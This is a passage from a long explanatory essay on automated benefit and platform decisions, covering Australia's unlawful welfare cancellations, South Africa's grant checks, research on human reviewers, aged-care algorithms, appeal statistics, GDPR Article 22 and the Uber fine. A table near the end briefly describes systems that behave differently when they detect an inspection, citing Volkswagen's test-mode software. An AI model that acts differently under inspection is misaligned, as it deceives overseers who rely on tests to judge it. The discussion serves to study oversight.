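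The state later reviewed 40,195 automatic fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 and found that 85 per cent were wrong. Among another 22,589 findings, in which employees had played some part, the error rate was lower but still 44 per cent. The state ended fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people whose money it had taken.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

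The Targeted Compliance Framework is a better test of automation than Robodebt or MiDAS, because officials examined individual cases before the most serious penalties, and Parliament added protections after Robodebt had failed. A defender of automation could say that Robodebt and MiDAS were simply bad designs.

Since July 2018, the framework has penalised people on unemployment and some other benefits who miss compulsory tasks, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. Private companies called employment service providers set most of the tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, or DEWR, is responsible for the policy, and another agency, Services Australia, pays and cancels the benefits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an investigation by the official who handles complaints about federal agencies, describes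 how the penalties escalate:

1. A person who misses a task without a valid reason may receive a demerit.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check whether the tasks are manageable.
3. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. If it decides that the person can manage the tasks, the person enters the "Penalty Zone".
4. In the Penalty Zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again.

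People can also lose a benefit by a shorter route. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks* explains that they normally have five business days to do what they missed or give a valid reason. If they do neither, the department suspends their payment and tells them what they must do to "reconnect". If they do it within four weeks, they receive the missing money. Otherwise, their benefit may be cancelled.

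The Antipoverty Centre, which campaigns against the penalties, reported nearly 350,000 suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, affecting more than 280,000 of the roughly 800,000 people with compulsory tasks (*Second damning report in two weeks exposes government’s wilful negligence*). The Guardian (2025) reported that some people lost their payments while in hospital with psychosis or after brain surgery, although they had sent in the paperwork. Even a suspension followed by full back pay can make someone miss the rent, and these benefits are already below the estimated poverty line.

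### "Must" becomes "may"

Until April 2022, an official who found no reasonable excuse for a third failure in the Penalty Zone had to cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. One example in the government's notes on the bill was a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

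Under the law, some people who had no excuse should now keep their benefit, but the software did not change and could not deal with them. It still continued the payment if an official recorded an excuse and cancelled it immediately if the official recorded a failure. This is Ashby's problem of too few responses, but here Parliament had ordered the missing response.

DEWR counts 985 such cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. All of them were unlawful, because nobody had considered whether to cancel. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 46 per cent of the people affected were Indigenous, compared with about 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

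The error began with a misunderstanding inside DEWR. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automatic cancellations worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording required. Both thought the amendment would bring the law into line with existing practice. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After a meeting in April 2021, DEWR repeated that it did not intend any process to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

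Later checks were unlikely to reveal the mistake. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, which still reflected the old law, and Services Australia checked decisions assuming the automation was lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations in July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised DEWR for letting job seekers bear the risk in the meantime.

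### From 964 people to 300,000

The figure of 964 covers one fault in one type of cancellation. In March 2025 DEWR paused several more penalties because of failures that had affected over 10,000 people, according to ACOSS, the national council of welfare organisations.

The largest estimate concerns the four weeks people have to reconnect. In December 2020 the department introduced the extra days for resolving a problem before suspension, and this change caused the software to use the wrong dates to calculate the four weeks. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* acknowledges that cancellations generally came too early. Suppose the system starts counting on 1 March but notifies a man on 8 March. He contacts his provider on 1 April, within four weeks of the notice, and learns that the system cancelled his payment on 29 March.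 DEWR did not discover the error until September 2024.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report cites a Guardian analysis that put the number of people whose payments were illegally cancelled at more than 300,000. DEWR replied in *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* that many of them may have lost nothing. People often stop responding because they have found work, and in earlier data, a large majority of those who did not reconnect reported having a job three months later.

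This is a reasonable point, because an unlawful cancellation does no financial harm to somebody who no longer needs the benefit. But a person with a job in June may have had no income in March. And even if 80 per cent of 300,000 people had lost nothing, the remaining 60,000 would be about sixty times the original count.

### What Deloitte found

DEWR commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the framework and its software. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), which the firm had to reissue to correct some of its references, could not give an assurance that the framework reliably produced lawful results. DEWR had a catalogue of more than 370 rules in the software but had not consistently linked them to the law or policy behind them. Staff had to work backwards from the code and the records to find out why the system had penalised someone. Deloitte also received no records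 of the decisions that the law required a person to make.

Three known defects had harmed at least 1,326 people. Two dated from the launch and went unnoticed for more than five years. Programmers introduced the third while trying to fix one of the others. In September 2024 an official ordered a halt to cancelling people's payments for not reconnecting, but the software cancelled another 45 people's payments between October and December.

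Deloitte nevertheless calculated an error rate below 0.01 per cent and argued that this did not justify suspending the whole framework. The rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. The system handled about 640,000 cases in an average month, or 38.4 million over five years if each person is counted again every month. Dividing the 1,326 people affected by 38.4 million gives 0.003 per cent. But most of those cases involved no penalty, and the 1,326 includes only people affected by the three known defects. All 985 cancellations for repeated failures after the law changed were errors.

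### Penalties resume

By July 2025, DEWR had paused all payment reductions and cancellations under the framework, though it continued to suspend payments for missed tasks. On 26 October 2026 it resumed two penalties: cancelling payments when people don't reconnect within four weeks, and suspending payments when people refuse suitable work.

Simon Duggan, who heads the department, had given his reasons for the restart in August, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. He wrote that the department is responsible for making sure its systems operate within the law, and called the restart an important step towards that. He made the restart conditional on successful tests, corrected software and better guidance for decision-makers. The department has since corrected the dates and rewritten its notices to explain what people must do, by when, and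 how to request a review.

The remaining penalties, including cancellation for repeated failures, are due to return in early 2027. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), DEWR promised that a person would first consider circumstances such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness.

Critics think the restart came too soon. Advocates object that the government has not shown how it fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions (Brookes, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, 2026). Welfare groups also warned that people could be left without money for food or rent (The Point, *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards*, 2026). The Australian Greens opposed the return of the penalties altogether (*Employment services “punishment without trial” is back*, 2026).

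The 2022 law required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility, but this has not happened yet. The department consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and says it is still considering the responses. It resumed automated penalties before completing this safeguard, which Parliament had ordered more than four years earlier.

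Correcting the dates removes a known fault, and the new notices should help. But an earlier repair to the same software introduced a new defect, so an independent check of the new cancellations would be stronger evidence than the department's description of its repairs.

### South Africa's relief grant

In May 2020 South Africa began paying a Social Relief of Distress grant of 350 rand a month, now 370 rand, to adults with almost no income. People applied by phone or online, and the social security agency, SASSA, checked their details against government databases. By 2022 more than 10 million people were receiving the grant. SASSA could hardly have reached so many people during a pandemic if it had needed to interview each applicant.

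The checks also shut out people who qualified. In June 2020 SASSA acknowledged that up to 85 per cent of the applicants it had rejected might have been rejected wrongly, largely because its unemployment insurance data were out of date. Later it relied on banks to check whether more than 624 rand had entered an applicant's account in a month. This measures deposits, which are only a proxy for income. A woman fails the test if her brother sends her 700 rand for their mother's medicine, even if she spends it all on the medicine.

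The Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that several of the grant's rules were unlawful and unconstitutional. These rules allowed only online applications, counted almost any deposit as income, relied on the bank and database checks, and kept applicants from submitting new evidence when they appealed. The government appealed the ruling, and judges heard the case in August 2026.

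The software followed the regulations, which included the bank test, so comparing the code with the regulations would have found no error. An agency also has to check whether the regulations are consistent with the statute and the constitution.

### Why the mistakes spread

Robodebt, MiDAS and the South African grant all used figures collected for another purpose. An annual tax total or a large deposit is a good reason to make enquiries, but the systems treated these figures as conclusive. The Targeted Compliance Framework had a different weakness. A missed appointment is usually a fact, but the software left out the judgement about what to do next.

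Automation also moved work from the agencies to the people they accused. When an official had to telephone an employer, weak cases took up the agency's time, so it had a reason to drop them. A letter costs almost nothing to send. If each of the 20,000 people who received a Robodebt letter in a week spent five hours looking for payslips, they did 100,000 hours of unpaid work, about as much as 2,600 full-time employees do in a week. None of this work appeared in the agency's budget, so the scheme looked far more efficient than it was.

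An agency can also leave people to find the evidence when it corrects its own mistakes. By December 2025, 604 of the 964 people whose benefits DEWR had unlawfully cancelled had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the process unfair because people who wanted more had to find old records of a loss that the government had caused. Under its newer scheme, DEWR usually accepts a written statement for the missed benefit and for other losses up to A$250, but it requires evidence for larger claims, and people still have to apply.

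Software can stop matching the law when either one changes. In 2022 the law changed but the software was not updated, and in 2020 a software change disrupted a deadline that had stayed the same. Citron's account of programmers who misread a law covers only part of this problem, because code that was correct at launch can become unlawful when the law changes.

A single fault then affects everyone in the same position, often before anyone complains. But agencies sometimes automate decisions even when there are few of them. Australia's 985 cancellations for repeated failures came to about 36 a month, so two officials could have handled them all and spent a full working day on each. Beer's argument that there are too many decisions for people to consider does not apply to a penalty this rare and severe. It applies better to suspensions, which numbered nearly 4,000 a day in early 2025, though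 the government could also choose to suspend fewer people.

### Evidence that would justify automatic penalties

Speed is most useful when a system pays people. If South Africa's system wrongly approves somebody for a month, the state loses 370 rand, but a person it wrongly refuses may go without food. An agency could therefore reasonably let software approve clear cases and send doubtful ones to staff, but require much stronger evidence before letting it refuse or stop a payment.

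That evidence should come first from a trial in which the software recommends penalties but cannot impose them. Experts would examine a random sample of its recommendations after speaking to the people affected. They would need to find no mistakes in about 300 cases to show that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, as with closures of the Maeslant barrier. The sample has to come from people the system would penalise, because including the hundreds of thousands it would not penalise would hide the errors, as it did in Deloitte's figure. The experts would also need separate samples of groups such as hospital patients.

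The agency would have to link every rule in the software to the law that authorises it, and run a set of test cases whenever the rule or the law changed. Lawyers outside the software team should write the cases and the correct answers. In 2022 the government's own notes contained a suitable case, in which a person misses a morning appointment and comes in the afternoon. If DEWR had run that case in a test version of the system, it would have found that officials could not record the failure and keep the payment going.

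During the trial and afterwards, payments should continue until the agency has confirmed that the person received its message and has considered any reply. Some people would then receive money they were not entitled to. At A$800 a fortnight, two extra weeks of benefit for each of the 985 cancellations would have cost at most A$788,000, less than DEWR has already paid in compensation for those cancellations.

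Even a system that applied the law perfectly might fail to help people into work, which is its purpose in Australia. The Ombudsman notes that unemployment is already close to the lowest rate the central bank thinks the economy can sustain, so many people will not find a job however hard they look. The government could test whether the penalties help by randomly assigning some districts to use reminders and offers of help instead, then comparing how many people in each group had work and a home a year later.

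## Whether reviewers and appeals correct automatic decisions

After a failure like Robodebt, people usually propose putting a human back into the process. Most laws on automatic decisions do the same, some by requiring an official to check a decision before it takes effect and others by letting the affected person appeal afterwards. Either safeguard can correct very little, because a reviewer may approve almost everything and most people with a good case may never appeal.

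### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator had to step in if something went wrong. Designers often automated a plant because they thought operators were unreliable, but still left them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, which could be the hardest ones.

An experienced operator can change a plant's output with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. A novice makes it swing around the target, much as a regulator does when its correction strength is too high. Bainbridge pointed out that this skill fades without use. After years of watching a computer, a former expert may perform like a novice when the computer fails, which is when the job needs more skill than usual. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying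 on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Watching is also difficult. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

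Bainbridge also wrote that an operator who must judge whether the computer is wrong has been given "an impossible task". If a plant uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, an operator who disagrees with it has little reason to trust their own judgement instead.

Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they get the least practice.

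Unlike a plant operator, an official who reviews benefit decisions can usually leave a case until the next day, but the other problems remain. Someone who checks 100 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and an official who has never decided a claim from scratch has little to compare the recommendations with.

### Rules that assume reviewers can do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can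 blame that person. Hindi's *Green* (2025) quotes him as saying that one reason reviewers struggle is that they often have many cases and a tight schedule.

Green proposed "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its reviewers could do what it expected of them. The public could then examine and reject the proposal. Under most current rules, the person harmed has to show afterwards that something went wrong.

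This would delay some useful systems, and agencies have rarely had to prove that their staff decide well without them. But agencies could get the evidence fairly cheaply by giving reviewers old cases with known answers and counting how many of the system's mistakes they catch.

### Experiments with biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment of this kind, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. More than 500 people in Italy and Germany first played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted how well an applicant would do.

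A "generic" version of the models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both, which lowered accuracy from about 91.5 to 84.5 per cent. The researchers asked 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources to choose between two applicants, twelve times. Their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair model's advice and a third had the generic model's. The researchers told those with advice which model it came from, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

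The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared among those advised by the fair model, while those advised by the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led professionals to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either model closely. Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as aversion to algorithms rather than blind trust in them. The difference hardly matters to a rejected applicant, because the advice still biased the decisions of people who ignored much of it.

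Thirteen of the professionals later joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job and only a few euros were at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply to a bank or a recruitment office. The interviews suggest that a real employer could make the bias worse if its managers preferred the biased result.

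In a later experiment at the University of Washington, people followed biased advice much more closely. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes how participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names and club memberships hinted at their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. TechRepublic reported the main result under the title *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, though HRD calls the subjects only "participants". Bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

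Differences in study design may explain much of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. The professionals in Europe compared applicants who differed in age, education and income, so they had their own reasons to disagree with the model. The participants in Washington had four equally good candidates, so any three made a reasonable shortlist. The bias was visible only across many shortlists. Even a careful reviewer who sees one case at a time can't be expected to notice it, but someone with the totals could.

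### When a reviewer makes things worse

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 decisions, catches 40 per cent of the mistakes and overturns 1 per cent of the correct decisions.

| | System wrong in 2% of cases | System wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 200 | 2,000 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 80 | 800 |
| New mistakes the reviewer makes | 98 | 80 |
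| Mistakes after review | 218 | 1,280 |

The same person makes the accurate system slightly worse and the inaccurate one much better. If c is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, f the share of correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns and e the system's error rate, review reduces the number of mistakes only when

c × e > f × (1 − e)

If 2 per cent of automatic decisions are wrong and the reviewer corrects 40 per cent of those, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than about one in 120 correct decisions.

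This counts every mistake equally, although wrongly cancelling a penalty usually does less harm than wrongly imposing one. Still, an agency uses its reviewers better by sending them the doubtful cases than by having them look briefly at every case.

### Assessors who could not say no

Australia's system for allocating home care has the opposite problem from the hiring experiments. Its assessors meet the person but cannot change the result, even if they are sure it is wrong.

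Since November 2025, an assessor has interviewed each older person who applies for aged care in Australia and entered the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. ANAO, the national audit office, describes the tool's method as a rules-based algorithm, so it is not a language model. One algorithm places the person in one of eight funding levels, and another sets their priority in the queue. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*, the levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and an error of one level changes a person's funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. The government had deliberately removed the power to override the result.

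The health department argued that a standard method would share out limited funding consistently. Two people with the same needs should get the same help, even if one has a more generous assessor. This concern is reasonable, since the professionals in the European experiment favoured some applicants over others without using any software.

Consistency is much less useful if the tool is consistently wrong, and nobody has established how often it is wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the system on 26 October 2026, but its investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions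 of the tool and earlier legislation. The department published information about the funding algorithm only on 6 October, and it is still unclear whether outside experts can reproduce a result from that information.

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had run the system unreasonably, and he did not need an error rate to do so. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". One family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a ten to eleven month wait.

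The department's response to earlier complaints fits Green's second criticism. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department blamed assessors for wrong results that it had forbidden them to correct. Assessors surely enter some answers wrongly, but the person who has just spent an hour with the applicant is the most likely to notice an absurd result.

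By July 2026, more than 1,000 people had asked for a review, according to Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. The Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, despite opposition from the governing Labor party. Under the bill, qualified assessors could overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Aged Care Guide reports that decision notices would also have to explain how the tool was used.

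The government instead promised its own review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In November, a Senate committee was still urging the government to change the law so that clinicians could override a result during the assessment (HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*).

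More than 390,000 people were receiving ongoing packages in June. If assessors used an override to move one in ten of them up a level, at an average of A$10,000 each, it would cost A$390 million a year. One member of parliament said the government left much more than that, A$1.4 billion, unspent in the last financial year. The minister blamed the underspending on providers' lack of capacity, so more generous assessments would not necessarily have led to more care.

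The better objection to the Senate's bill is that it would correct mistakes in only one direction. Assessors would raise levels that were too low and leave alone those that were too high, so average funding would rise even if the tool had been right on average. The government could deal with this by letting assessors adjust a result either way with a written reason, and having a second assessor examine a random sample of cases. Every override would also help identify which of the tool's questions work badly.

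### What appeals can measure

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people object when an online platform removes a post or suspends an account. The platform must give its reasons. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, although its decision does not bind the platform. All but the smallest platforms must publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed.

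It is tempting to read the share of successful complaints as the system's error rate. Suppose that a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts, 4,000 users appeal and the platform restores 1,200 of the posts, or 30 per cent. Assume too that the people who hear the appeals are always right. At least two very different systems could produce these figures:

| | Few mistakes | Many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
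| Wrong removals | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Correct removals | 98,000 | 60,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Successful appeals | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate for all removals | 2% | 40% |

In the first case, 60 per cent of wronged users appeal. In the second, only 3 per cent do, perhaps because the form is tedious or they don't know they can appeal. The published figures show only that at least 1,200 of the removals were wrong. If every removal that wasn't appealed was also wrong, the error rate would be 97.2 per cent.

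Experts could tell the two systems apart by examining 1,000 of the 96,000 removals that nobody appealed. They would expect to find about 8 mistakes in the first system and about 400 in the second. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, but these are informative only if they come from a sample like this.

Changes in the share of successful appeals are just as hard to interpret. If a platform makes its form easier to use, the share might fall because more people with weak cases appeal, or rise because people with strong cases no longer give up. A platform could also improve its figure by discouraging the people most likely to win. And hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour. The 1,000 requests for review in Australia therefore cannot show how often the aged-care tool is wrong, and they almost certainly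 leave out the people it gave too much.

Appeals are more useful for finding mistakes than for estimating how many there are. In the first column of the table, a reviewer would find 2 mistakes in every 100 removals chosen at random, but 30 in every 100 appeals. By the earlier arithmetic, a fallible reviewer therefore does far more good by reviewing appeals. But 800 wrong removals would remain in the first column, or 38,800 in the second, and random checks are the only way to learn which column applies.

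### When a decision counts as automated

European law holds that, by default, a machine should not make important decisions about people by itself. The idea goes back to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing some judgements of human behaviour solely on automated processing. Its current form is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, as refusing a benefit or an online loan application does.

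An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

A company could avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying somebody to click "approve". Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities limit this by requiring meaningful human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice limited it further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

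Without that ruling, the applicant would have been in what Davies calls an accountability sink. The lender could not explain the score, and the agency could say that it had refused nobody a loan. The ruling also makes the legal question depend partly on how often lenders reject applicants with low scores. If a bank rejects 99 per cent of applicants below a certain score, its staff are presumably not deciding much. A lower figure would be harder to judge, because advice that people often ignore can still change who gets rejected, as the European hiring experiment shows.

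### The Uber fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22. The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a complaint for more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human intervention. It also found that no human was involved in some permanent deactivations over low ratings, the practice O'Reilly had praised.

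Uber disputes the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's turnover, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) puts the fine at almost 2 per cent of worldwide turnover for 2025.

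Uber has appealed. The number of drivers affected bears on the size of the penalty, but a driver who loses all income from the app overnight is harmed just as much when few others are. On permanent deactivation, much will depend on whether people really reviewed the cases. Uber's records could help to settle that: twenty-minute reviews that sometimes restored the account would support the company, but it would be hard to call the review meaningful if reviewers took ten seconds and restored nobody.

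### Reviewing before or afterwards

Britain moved away from the European starting point when its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that a company can rely on its own legitimate interests, which EU law does not accept as a ground for such decisions. The company must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain a human review. The law firm warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been lawful in Britain either.

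The British approach saves reviewers from approving thousands of routine decisions, which the experiments suggest they would do badly. But it corrects mistakes only when people ask for a review. If a lender's software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 50 of them object, 950 mistakes remain even if the reviewer gets every case right. Companies in the EU can also automate decisions on the basis of a contract or consent and offer a review afterwards, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to.

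The EU's Platform Work Directive sets stricter rules for decisions about people who find work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must have enough overseers, with the training and authority to override its systems, and may not punish them for doing so. A worker can ask for a review and must get a reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the system.

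Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In any country that has not done so, drivers like those in the Uber case still have to rely mainly on the GDPR and argue about whether a decision was solely automated.

### What makes review work

A reviewer needs enough time to disagree. Approving a recommendation takes a click, while rejecting one usually means reading the file, telephoning somebody and writing down a reason. If managers base the daily quota on how long an approval takes, reviewers in effect have to approve. An agency can test whether reviewers catch errors by including old cases in which the recommendation is known to be right or wrong. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures makes operators distrust it, so the agency should tell reviewers that some of the files are tests.

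Reviewers also need information the system did not have. An official who sees only the data behind the original decision can do little more than repeat the calculation. Applicants for South Africa's relief grant, for example, could not submit new evidence when they appealed. The person appealing needs information too. Older Australians often did not know the reasoning behind their funding level, so those who challenged it did not know which answer had produced it. Publishing the algorithm may not help, because it can easily be what Murray-Rust and colleagues call "nominal transparency", information that people cannot understand or use.

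Reviewers need more than formal permission to override a system. The professionals in the European study were entirely free to reject the model's advice, but those interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* recommends that companies publish how much decision-making power their oversight teams have and what training they receive. It would also help to publish how often reviewers overturn a decision. A rate close to zero can mean that the system is excellent or that nobody dares to disagree with it, so an outside expert should re-examine some of the decisions that reviewers approved.

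A reviewer who corrects one case at a time leaves the faulty rule in place, even if each correction is right. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* reports that the Ombudsman criticised Australia's health department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults in the aged-care system. To find such faults, an agency has to record which rule or question produced each decision it reverses. If 30 people win appeals in a month because the software misreads the same answer about falls at home, somebody with power over the software should have to suspend that rule or justify keeping it. If the software has misread 5,000 other people's answers in the same way, the agency should reopen their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

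## What inspection can and cannot show

An agency can trace a run of successful appeals to a faulty rule only if someone can find out which rule the software applied. Several things can prevent people from finding out, and they need different remedies.

### Why a system is hard to see into

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity in algorithms. The owner may keep the system secret, most people cannot read code, and a machine-learning model may be too complex for even an expert to follow. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) adapts Burrell's idea to the institutions that oversee AI and describes six forms of opacity. Two of these, beyond Burrell's three, matter for delegated regulators. An inspector may have too many systems to review, and a system may behave differently when it detects an inspection.

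| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The maker of COMPAS treats its method as a trade secret | Disclosure, at least to an inspector |
| Lack of expertise | A claimant receives the code of a benefit system | An expert who works for the claimant |
| Complexity | Every word of an email affects a spam filter's result | Testing, or a simpler model |
| Volume | The US medical regulator has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI | More staff and random checks |
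| Adaptation to tests | Volkswagen's engine software cut emissions when it detected a test | Tests that the system cannot recognise |

Disclosure helps most when the problem is secrecy. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, and Rost notes that anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company released the method. The Wisconsin Supreme Court could not check it in 2016, but let judges keep using the scores as long as they received written warnings and did not let a score determine the sentence. An order to disclose the method would have made that check possible. Disclosure would have done little in the Volkswagen case, because regulators already had the test results, which described cars in test mode.

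Rost also describes arrangements in which a company sets its own standards, runs its own tests and interprets the results. Disclosure achieves little there because no outsider has the authority to act on what is disclosed. Rost was the only rater of the six arrangements and offers the pattern as a hypothesis, since the most capable AI systems in the sample were also subject to some of the weakest institutions.

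### Published code and public registers

Published source code shows experts the exact rule the computer follows. This can be decisive when programmers wrote the rules by hand. For example, an outside lawyer with a technical adviser could have found Colorado's question about begging by reading the code. However, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) calls published code a partial solution at best. Even experts struggle to predict what a large program will do. If the system uses machine learning, the code may show only how the model learned.

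Published code also cannot show that an agency actually used it. The United States awards about 50,000 immigrant visas a year by lottery. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming error meant that about 90 per cent of the winners came from the first two days of the entry period. That fault was visible in the results, but if an official reran a correct lottery program until a friend won, neither the code nor the list of winners would reveal it.

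A public register lists the systems that an authority uses, so journalists and researchers at least know what to ask about. Amsterdam and Helsinki started registers in 2020. Readers are most easily misled by what a register omits. Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. An accurate entry can also leave out the problem with a system. "Compares reported income with tax records" would have accurately described Robodebt without mentioning the averaging of income.

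Australia's new disclosure duty has the same weakness. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and most larger businesses must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect somebody's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of information used, and the kinds of decision that a program makes alone or contributes to substantially and directly. It does not have to give the rule, the error rate or the reasons for individual decisions. The policies will mainly help auditors and journalists decide where to start.

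### Explaining one decision

Someone who has been refused a loan or lost a benefit usually wants that one decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different to change the result. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

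Suppose a lender uses this formula and approves anyone who scores at least 50:

score = income in thousands of euros + 4 × years in current job

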